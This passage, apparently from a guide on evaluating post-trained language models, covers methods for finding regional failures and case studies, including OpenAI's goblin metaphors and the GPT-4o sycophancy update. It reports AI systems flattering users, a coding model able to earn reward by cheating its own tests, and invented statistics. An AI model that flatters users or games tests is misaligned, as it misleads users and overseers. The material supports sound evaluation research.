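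Suppose 2% of the starting policy's answers and 10% of the trained policy's contain an invented statistic. Each of these answers has a quality of −1, and all others have a quality of 0. Within the region of answers that contain an invented statistic, the average quality is −1 for both policies, so comparing those averages shows no change. But the average quality of all answers has fallen from −0.02 to −0.10, because the region is five times as common. Evaluators should therefore report how often responses fall in the region as well as how good those responses are.

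Another mistake is to select pairs of answers based on only one policy's response. Suppose both policies invent a statistic in 10% of their answers, on different prompts. If an evaluator looks only at pairs in which the trained policy invented one, the starting policy's answers will mostly be better, and training will seem to have done harm. Selecting pairs in which the starting policy invented one would make training seem beneficial. Neither conclusion is right, because both policies invent statistics at the same rate.

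*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) defines two measures that avoid both problems. A judge looks at pairs of responses to prompts that played no part in writing the description. The *frequency* of the description is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its *accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which it correctly identifies which model shows the behaviour:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where it applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it is right}}{\text{pairs where it applies}}$$

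Suppose the description is "the trained policy invents statistics". In 500 pairs, only the trained policy does so in 45 and only the starting policy does so in 5. The frequency is 10% (50 of 500) and the accuracy is 90% (45 of 50). If the two policies invented statistics equally often, the accuracy would be about 50%, and 90% is 5.7 standard errors above that.

The AUC is much less sensitive to behaviour this rare. Even if the discriminator detected every invented statistic, the AUC in this example would be only 0.54, because 90% of the pairs contain no difference. In the real changes Pope and colleagues studied, the weakest descriptions to pass had AUCs of about 0.57 to 0.62, so a description of the invented statistics would probably have failed. They acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures because it examines typical responses. It therefore makes sense to have a language model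 propose differences and then measure the frequency and accuracy of each.

### Comparing probabilities word by word

BehaviorBox, a method developed by Tjuatja and Neubig, compares the probabilities that two models give to each word in existing text, without generating any responses. It combines these probabilities with a list of 768 numbers that represents the word in its context. It then trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that rebuilds each combined list from a few of 3,000 learned features. Words that activate the same feature tend to have similar contexts and a similar gap in probability. The method keeps the features with a large gap. A language model labels them, and people correct the labels where needed.

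The labels can be very specific, such as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. Tjuatja and Neubig compared several models on about 80 million words, including Llama 2 7B before and after it became a chat model. The chat version was worse overall at predicting text, with a *perplexity* of 13.9 compared with 9.9. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two versions, including several kinds of narrative style.

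They also checked whether differences in probability predict what models write. They used a comparison of Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B to predict which model would use each of eight strings, such as commas or "https", more often. Six of the predictions were correct in 500 texts from each model. This is encouraging, but they tested punctuation, formatting and single words, not behaviour such as flattery or invented evidence.

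BehaviorBox is less suited than Pope's method to finding new failures, because its text comes from existing sources such as books and websites. If none of these sources contains the kind of invented statistic that the policy has learned to write, no feature will represent it. Running BehaviorBox on the trained policy's own responses might solve this. The features would then show which kinds of wording contribute most to the KL divergence, but not whether that wording is worse.

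### An agent before and after training

Policies that use tools produce a record of every command they run, so evaluators can compare how they worked as well as whether they succeeded. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent as part of the OpenThoughts-Agent project. They first trained it on another model's solutions to programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on short Python problems. They rewarded the agent only when its program passed all the tests, and they used no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved before and after reinforcement learning, with standard errors.

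| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks, fixing bugs in real software) | 23.7 ± 1.6 | 35.7 ± 1.8 |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks in a terminal) | 14.8 ± 1.4 | 16.0 ± 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 harder tasks in a terminal) | 6.7 ± 1.1 | 13.5 ± 1.5 |

The gains on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are much larger than the noise, while the gain on TBLite could be chance. Three nearly identical training runs had averages within 1.6 points of each other on these benchmarks, so the overall improvement didn't come from one lucky run. The agent also went from long loops of thinking and searching files to usually exploring briefly, making a change and submitting it.

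A net gain of 12 tasks in 100 could mean that the agent gained 12 and lost none, or that it gained 30 and lost 18. The difference matters to someone who relied on the 18. An audit should therefore compare each task's result before and after training, and list the tasks gained and lost separately.

This list can be misleading if each version of the agent attempts each task only once. If both versions solve a task half the time, the task will appear lost in a quarter of comparisons and gained in another quarter. With 20 such tasks, the list would include about five losses even though nothing had changed. Raoof and colleagues ran every task three times. With three attempts, an evaluator can count a task as lost only if the agent solved it every time before training and never afterwards, which would happen by chance for only one in 64 of these tasks.

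The audit should also count what the reward didn't measure, such as failed commands, repeated steps and changes to files unrelated to the task. It should adjust these counts for the length of the record. If an agent goes from 4 failed commands out of 40 per task to 6 out of 60, it makes 50% more errors per task but its error rate is the same. Comparing only the tasks that both versions solved also helps, because newly solved tasks are probably harder and may involve more errors. Whether more errors are harmful depends on where the agent works. Trying a command to see if it works does little harm in a disposable test environment but could do real damage on a company's servers.

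Results on other kinds of task are worth checking too. Across seven benchmarks, the agent averaged 27.9%, compared with 24.3% for a related model trained on 10,000 examples without reinforcement learning. But on BFCL-Parity, which tests function calling, the agent scored 71.5% and the related model 79.4%. The related model wasn't the agent's starting policy, so reinforcement learning may not have caused this gap. Still, anyone choosing by average score would have picked the model that was worse at calling functions.

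### Searching until a region appears

Anyone who looks at enough groups will find one that looks bad. Suppose a policy has a true win rate of 55% in each of 20 categories, with 50 test prompts in each. The worst category will show a win rate of about 42% on average, purely by chance. If the evaluator retests that category on new prompts, its win rate will return to about 55%. Even a region with a real problem will usually look worse when it is first found than when it is retested.

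Automated searches make this harder to correct, because a language model can go through many possible patterns and report only the most striking. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use language models to find patterns in another model's behaviour. Depending on the method, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. They point out that a few failure cases don't establish a *failure mode*, which is a pattern that predicts what the model will do on similar prompts.

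Their basic remedy is to spend half of the available queries on the search and the other half on testing the patterns it finds. They turn each p-value from the second half into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no pattern:

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

The gambler's money from the previous section's test for behavioural shift is also an e-value. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and 0.0001 becomes 50. To keep the false discovery rate below α with up to *K* patterns, one finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least *K*/(*k*α), and accepts the *k* patterns with the largest e-values. With 20 patterns and α = 10%, the threshold is 200 for accepting a single pattern and 40 each for accepting five together.

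This standard is hard to meet. The weak category at the start of this section had a p-value of 0.0047 with 50 prompts, which gives an e-value of about 7. With 200 prompts, its e-value would be about 4,000. The guarantee holds however the patterns are related to each other, which is an advantage over the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This matters because a search often produces several versions of the same pattern, such as "longer answers", "more headings" and "more bullet points".

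When Madras and colleagues added this step to existing methods, the false discovery rate fell to about the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns with the same number of queries. This is usually worthwhile in an audit of a trained policy, because investigating a false pattern can waste days of work. A team looking for a very dangerous failure might reasonably accept more false patterns.

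Part of the loss comes from having to set *K* before the search. If *K* is 100 but the search produces only 20 patterns, each must show five times as much evidence as necessary. Madras and colleagues developed DISCO, which uses the number of patterns actually tested, but it limits how much the search can use earlier results to choose the next pattern. The search can use only a rough range for each e-value, and it must stop testing a pattern once the evidence reaches a set level or the pattern has had its maximum number of rounds. In their experiments, DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

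Before collecting new prompts or responses, the evaluator should write down a rule for which ones belong to the suspected region. Both policies then answer the new prompts, and the reference judge grades the answers once. An evaluator who changes the rule after seeing the grades needs to test the new rule on another set of prompts.

New prompts correct for luck but not for the reference judge's errors, such as scoring responses too low because they use headings. Before treating a region as a failure of the policy, someone should read a sample of the policy's responses there or have a different kind of judge grade them.

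## Tracing a regional failure to its cause

Suppose tests on new prompts have confirmed that a policy now ends more of its medical answers with an invented statistic. The developers could retrain the reward model, add a criterion to the reward, clean the training data or replace the judge, but most of that work would be wasted if the cause lay elsewhere. The table lists six possible causes and a test for each.

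| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model overrates the region | Rescore matched responses, or edit one feature and rescore | The feature raises the score without raising quality |
| The reward omits a criterion | Make a response worse in one respect and rescore | The score hardly changes |
| Behaviour rewarded in one condition spreads to others | Compare rates with and without the condition, then retrain without its reward | The behaviour grows in both conditions, but in neither after retraining |
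| Later training data contain the policy's own outputs | Search the data, then retrain on filtered data | The behaviour is common in the data and rarer after filtering |
| The drift owes nothing to reward error | Rescore matched responses, then retrain with other random seeds | The reward is indifferent to the behaviour, and each run develops different habits |
| The judge is at fault | Give edited responses to both the judge and experts | The judge's grades change where the experts' do not |

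It makes sense to check the judge first, because if the judge is wrong there may be no failure to explain. Rescoring comes next because it takes little compute. Retraining gives the strongest evidence about causes in training, but it takes so much compute that developers should save it for explanations the other tests haven't ruled out. A failure can have more than one cause, as the following two cases from OpenAI probably show.

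### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of a harmless but persistent habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. When mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) asked for playful language.

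Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. The ratio of the two rates is therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

The average Nerdy response mentioned goblins 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere. This shows where to look but doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the system prompt encouraged whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. Giving one policy the same user prompts with and without the Nerdy system prompt would remove the difference in users. Making that comparison before and after training would separate the effect of the system prompt from that of training.

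#### Whether the reward favoured creatures

OpenAI next compared responses produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

A reward with no preference would favour creatures in about half of the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. Even with so few, 16 or more would favour creatures by chance only about 1.3% of the time if the datasets were independent. So the preference was probably real, though OpenAI's text doesn't give its size in points of reward.

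A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To test whether the goblin itself raises the score, one could replace it with an equally playful image, such as a tangled headphone cable, and rescore the response. OpenAI does not describe such a test.

#### Whether the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on. Yet when OpenAI tracked both conditions during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from one condition to the other.

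One would expect this pattern if training raised the word's logit by the same amount under every system prompt. For a rare word, adding 1.6 to the logit multiplies its probability by about five. A rate of 1% would become about 5%, and a rate of 0.01% would become about 0.05%. The policy would have learned to mention goblins more often, but not to restrict them to the Nerdy personality.

Growth by the same proportion in both conditions also leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If users' traffic behaved like the training samples, most of the 78-fold difference existed before the reward had any effect. The personality's system prompt would then have introduced the goblins, and the reward would have multiplied them everywhere.

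A second reward that favoured creatures in every condition could have produced the same curves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the habit spread. The decisive test would be to retrain from the same starting policy without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such run. If creature mentions still rose in ordinary conversations without that reward, something else would be responsible.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a more controlled way to study how a behaviour spreads. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems and gave the main reward if either the real tests passed or the model's own test function ran without an error. The model could therefore get the same main reward by cheating as by solving the problem. They trained with prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" and planned comparisons across other system prompts, including an empty one. Because they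 know which behaviour they rewarded and under which prompt, they can measure how far it spreads.

Developers sometimes want behaviour to spread beyond the conditions it was trained in. OpenAI reports on its Alignment Blog that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its model's behaviour more broadly. A test for spread should measure useful behaviour as well as faults, because a repair that confines training to one condition could stop both from spreading.

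#### The policy's own outputs as training data

OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop in which the reward makes creatures more common in the policy's responses, developers reuse some of those responses for supervised fine-tuning, and the next policy learns to mention creatures even more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

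The search shows that the data contained the habit, but the claim that the data strengthened it is an inference, because OpenAI reports no comparison between policies trained with and without those examples. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, which is consistent with the loop. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use.

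OpenAI's repair doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because it both removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.4's creature mentions fell in March, but OpenAI attributes this to retiring the Nerdy personality. If the rate of mentions for Nerdy users had fallen to the rate for other users, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% with no change in the policy.

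### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

The goblins were easy to count once someone had noticed them, but a year earlier OpenAI's measurements did not detect a more serious failure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began rolling the update back on April 28.

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a fuller post-mortem published on May 2, 2025, describes what OpenAI knew before release. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's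 behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, overruling the expert testers, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), commenting on the post-mortem, considered it the company's biggest miss.

The user tests were also less independent than they appeared. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings as one of their measures. If users liked flattery, it would raise both the reward and the test result. Of the three sources, only the expert testers gave any warning, perhaps because they weren't simply reporting whether they liked an answer.

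#### Several changes at once

In its post-mortem, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A calculation shows how this can happen without either reward changing. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, the thumbs reward scores it 1.5 points above, and the thumbs reward has a weight of *w*. The flattering answer's total advantage is

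$$-(1-w) + 1.5w = 2.5w - 1$$

The honest answer is still 0.25 points ahead at a weight of 0.3, but the flattering answer leads by the same margin at 0.5. The primary reward model would pass a test in both cases. Evaluators therefore need to rescore matched responses with the total reward that training maximised, as well as with each component.

Combined causes also complicate retraining. Suppose a flattering answer starts 1 point behind an honest one, and each of two changes raises its relative score by 0.6 points. With either change alone it is still 0.4 points behind, but with both it is 0.2 points ahead. A developer who adds the changes one at a time will blame neither, while one who removes them one at a time from the full update will blame both. Training all four versions (neither change, each alone, and both) would show that the failure occurs only when the changes are combined.

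Testing every combination of five changes would require 32 versions, so rescoring is useful for excluding changes that barely affect the reward. Some conditions can be tested without retraining. For example, running the same prompts with memory on and off would measure memory's effect on the finished policy. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no retraining that isolates the thumbs reward, so the thumbs reward is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

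### Testing what a reward model responds to

When suspicion falls on a reward model, a natural first step is to look for features that go with high scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a small open reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of responses. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted the regression

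$$r = \alpha_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_k \beta_k f_k + \text{error}$$

where $f_k$ is 1 if the response has feature *k* and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_{\text{prompt}}$ allows for differences between prompts. They call the coefficient $\beta_k$ the *feature imprint*. It estimates how many more points a response with the feature gets than one without it, if their other labelled features are the same.

Training on the pairs raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2 after training, so harmlessness affected them substantially. Eloquence still had a positive imprint, but this doesn't establish a bias, because eloquent answers may also be clearer or more accurate in ways that the 19 labels didn't cover.

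The study also shows why an evaluator should check the preference data before attributing a failure to the reward model. After training, the reward model scored the response people had rejected higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's choices matched the human labels on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. Some of the human labels may have been ambiguous or wrong. The two models may also share biases, so careful human readers should check a sample of these pairs before anyone calls the labels wrong.

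#### A pattern in the data or a habit of the model

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates patterns in a dataset from patterns that a model uses. A language model proposes surface features, such as whether a response contains more than three headings, and writes each one as short code that returns true or false for any text. The method tests whether each feature is associated with a label in one part of the data, controls the false discovery rate, and tests again in another part.

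It then edits texts to remove the feature while keeping their meaning, and measures whether the model's prediction changes. On a dataset of sentence pairs, this confirmed nine of ten features for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a classifier trained on the same data. On sentiment data, the method found no feature that the model exploited.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two stages to RewardBench 2 and found surface patterns in its preference data, but they did not use the editing test to check whether any reward model relied on them. An evaluator can treat such patterns as leads, but still has to run the editing test on the reward model that trained the policy.

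#### Changing one feature

*DynaCF* (2026) gives a precise way to score such edits. Let *m* be the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. Editing a surface feature of the preferred response, with its content unchanged, gives a new margin *m*′. The sensitivity to that edit is

$$\Delta = |m - m'|$$

and the preference has flipped if *m* was positive and *m*′ is negative. Suppose a preferred response with headings scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 1.5. Without the headings, the preferred response scores 1.2. The margin changes from 0.5 to −0.3, so the sensitivity is 0.8 and the preference flips.

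The evaluator still has to think of headings first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two responses and propose the features that made a reward model prefer one of them. A feature passes their test only if adding it to the lower-scoring response raises that response's score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that one's score. They then trained the language model to produce explanations like those that passed.

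On three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training. The improvement is useful, but more than half of even the best explainer's proposals were wrong or at least unconfirmed. Its explanations are worth testing but shouldn't be listed as causes without that testing.

The method also found six possible biases in one reward model, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's details. The published examples show how difficult it is to change only one feature of an answer. In one, a user asks what performance to expect from a model whose expected accuracy is about 70%, and the edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in that estimate. He and colleagues treat this as a stylistic signal of credibility, but the number is a new factual claim that the question doesn't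 support. A reward model that scored this answer higher would be failing to penalise an invented claim, which needs a different fix from a preference for cautious wording.

Rewriting can change a score by itself, because the new text has the style of the model that rewrote it. He et al. mention an earlier correction that rewrites each response twice. Suppose a response with headings scores 2.0, its rewrite without headings scores 1.2, and a second rewrite that restores the headings scores 1.7. The headings are worth 0.5 points, the difference between the two rewrites. The other 0.3 points of the initial 0.8-point drop came from rewriting.

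#### Whether the bias is large enough

Even a confirmed bias may be too small to explain what happened to the policy. For the ideal KL-penalised policy described earlier, a feature that adds δ points to otherwise similar responses multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{\delta/\tau}$. If headings add 0.1 points and τ is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.22, so headings that began in 2% of responses would reach only 2.4%. To reach 10%, they would have to add about 0.85 points.

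A discrepancy that large suggests another cause. Headings may have become more frequent because they accompany good answers, because training in another condition encouraged them, or because they were common in reused data. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so this calculation can rule out a bias that is far too small to explain the growth, but it can't determine exactly how much of the growth a bias caused.

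A stronger test is to reduce the bias and train again. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the reward model's internal representation that correlates with an attribute such as length, then changed the last layer's weights so that the score depended less on that direction. They trained policies from two model families with the original and the edited reward. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses trained with the edited reward to be less needlessly long and less sycophantic, at comparable quality. This supports a causal link between the reward's bias and the policy's behaviour, although the edit can also affect other attributes that tend to occur with the targeted one.

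#### An omitted criterion and a faulty judge

The same method can reveal errors that the reward doesn't penalize. An evaluator can change a correct drug dose in a medical answer to a dangerous one and leave the rest unchanged. If the score hardly changes, the reward doesn't measure whether doses are correct. This can happen when a rubric only checks that the answer mentions a dose. The developers then have to add the missing criterion or use a check that can detect the error, because removing a bias towards length or confidence won't fix the problem.

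To check the judge, the evaluator has both the judge and independent experts grade edited and unedited responses. If removing headings raises the judge's grade by a point but the experts see no difference in quality, the judge is biased against headings, and the apparent failure may come from that bias. If the judge and the experts both penalize a wrong dose but the reward model doesn't, the judge has detected a real failure.

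### Drift when the reward is correct

A policy can also change in ways that no reward favoured. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study policies trained with *verifiable rewards*, such as 1 point if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 otherwise. These policies write out their reasoning before the answer, but the reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can become strange or hard to read without affecting the score.

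They define language drift as the divergence of the policy from a hypothetical distribution of human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big]$$

They prove that this can grow without limit while the reward keeps rising. In supervised fine-tuning it has a finite limit, because the policy must keep giving reasonable probability to a fixed set of example texts. The theorem for verifiable rewards shows that drift is possible, not that training will cause it.

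Another theorem holds that any limit on language drift also limits the highest achievable reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that readable reasoning may be incompatible with the best performance. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the definition of drift includes changes in the final answer. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and the policy does so 99.9% of the time, with the same reasoning text. The divergence is 0.37 nats, and it grows without bound as the policy approaches certainty, even though the reasoning stays just as readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can occur entirely in the answers, but they still count it as language drift because the link between reasoning and answer has changed.

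#### The experiment

The researchers trained three small base models on school maths problems, using verifiable rewards or supervised fine-tuning, with five random seeds for each. To measure readability, they gave other language models increasingly long parts of the policy's reasoning and asked them to guess its answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after training with verifiable rewards than after supervised fine-tuning, even between checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

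Sullivan and Koller think this is because the task was new to Llama and Gemma, whereas Qwen could already do much of it. Qwen's base model often gave the right answer and then kept writing new questions, so much of its apparent improvement came from learning to stop. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one dataset. The comparison also doesn't show how far each policy moved from its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions, which may have made those policies easier to read, and this could explain some of the difference.

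Comparing runs with different random seeds can help diagnose a failure. Llama and Gemma policies trained with verifiable rewards were harder for other runs of the same kind to follow than policies from supervised fine-tuning were, which suggests that each run had developed its own way of writing. A reward model that strongly favours headings should produce more headings in most runs. If one run develops odd abbreviations, another mixes languages and a third does neither, there is less reason to suspect that the reward model favours either habit. This evidence isn't conclusive, because different runs can also find different ways to exploit the same reward.

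Comparing matched responses helps confirm the diagnosis. If a readable and an unreadable solution both reach the right answer, the reward gives each 1 point, so it does not favour unreadable text. Whether this is a failure of the reward depends on what the developers wanted. If people need to read the reasoning, the reward should have included readability. Adding it may reduce performance, as DeepSeek found when it made its model's reasoning more readable by penalising mixed languages.

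### Checking a repair

A successful repair has to restore the region without damaging others. Evaluators should give the starting, failed and repaired policies the same new prompts to see whether quality in the region has recovered fully or only partly. If the failure is a behaviour, they should also measure how often it occurs in all three policies.

An unchanged average is poor evidence that performance in other regions has not dropped. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three corrections to the reward model FsfairX. The better response has the more elaborate style in the Easy part of its test and the plainer style in the Hard part. The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent.

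| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 | 38.61 |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 | 22.84 |
| Length correction by regression | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 | −20.43 |
| Edit to selected neurons | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 | 39.91 |

The regression left overall accuracy almost unchanged but reversed the bias. The original reward model did much better when the good answer was elaborate, and the corrected one did much better when the good answer was plain. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both. The neuron edit that Shinoda and colleagues propose avoided this reversal but left FsfairX's bias slightly larger than before.

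They also trained Llama policies by DPO on pairs that each version had labelled. With the regression, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 49.7% to 47.1%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 43.1%. Developers therefore have to decide whether they wanted shorter or better answers before they can say the repair worked.

General retraining can have a similar side effect. He and colleagues compared training on targeted pairs with training on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The ordinary pairs improved overall resistance to superficial cues in all three reward models, but accuracy on sycophantic responses fell by 2.4, 5.2 and 3.3 percentage points. Judging by the percentages, the category probably has 210 test pairs, in which case the drops amount to only 5, 11 and 7 pairs and may be partly due to chance. Targeted pairs raised accuracy on sycophancy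 in two of the models, but in the third it stayed 2.4 points below its original level.

Showing that a policy has not got worse in a region takes more data than failing to detect a decline. With 200 prompts, a measured win rate of 48% against the starting policy is compatible with a true rate of about 41% to 55%. Suppose the developers will tolerate a true rate no lower than 45%. If the true rate is 50%, they need about 860 prompts in that region for a 90% chance of ruling out a rate below 45%, using a one-sided 5% test. They should set this tolerance before testing and use larger samples where a small decline would be serious.

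#### When the failure returns in another form

A narrow fix can leave the underlying habit in place. If developers count only "goblin" and "gremlin", a policy that now writes about raccoons instead will appear fixed. A better test counts all unnecessary creature metaphors. Evaluators should also repeat the open-ended comparison from the previous section, because counting known symptoms can't reveal new ones.

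Evaluators need to know whether they are testing the policy alone or with an instruction that hides its behaviour. After GPT-5.5 showed the habit, OpenAI told the model in Codex's instructions not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an article in The Decoder, quotes the instruction, which names the six creatures OpenAI had found and also covers animals and creatures in general. Such an instruction may be a sensible way to help users quickly, but evaluators have to test without it to learn whether training has removed the habit.

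The repaired policy also needs as much optimisation as the failed one received, because a remedy may only delay the failure, as dropping rubric criteria did in the medical runs described earlier. If the original policy failed at step 400, a clean result at step 200 is weak evidence that the repair worked. The evaluators should continue training past step 400, with more than one random seed if they have enough compute.

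Fixing one model can leave the cause in place for the next. OpenAI had already retired the Nerdy personality when employees noticed creatures in the responses of GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Developers should keep prompts from the affected region in the tests for later models and search old responses for the behaviour before reusing them as training data.
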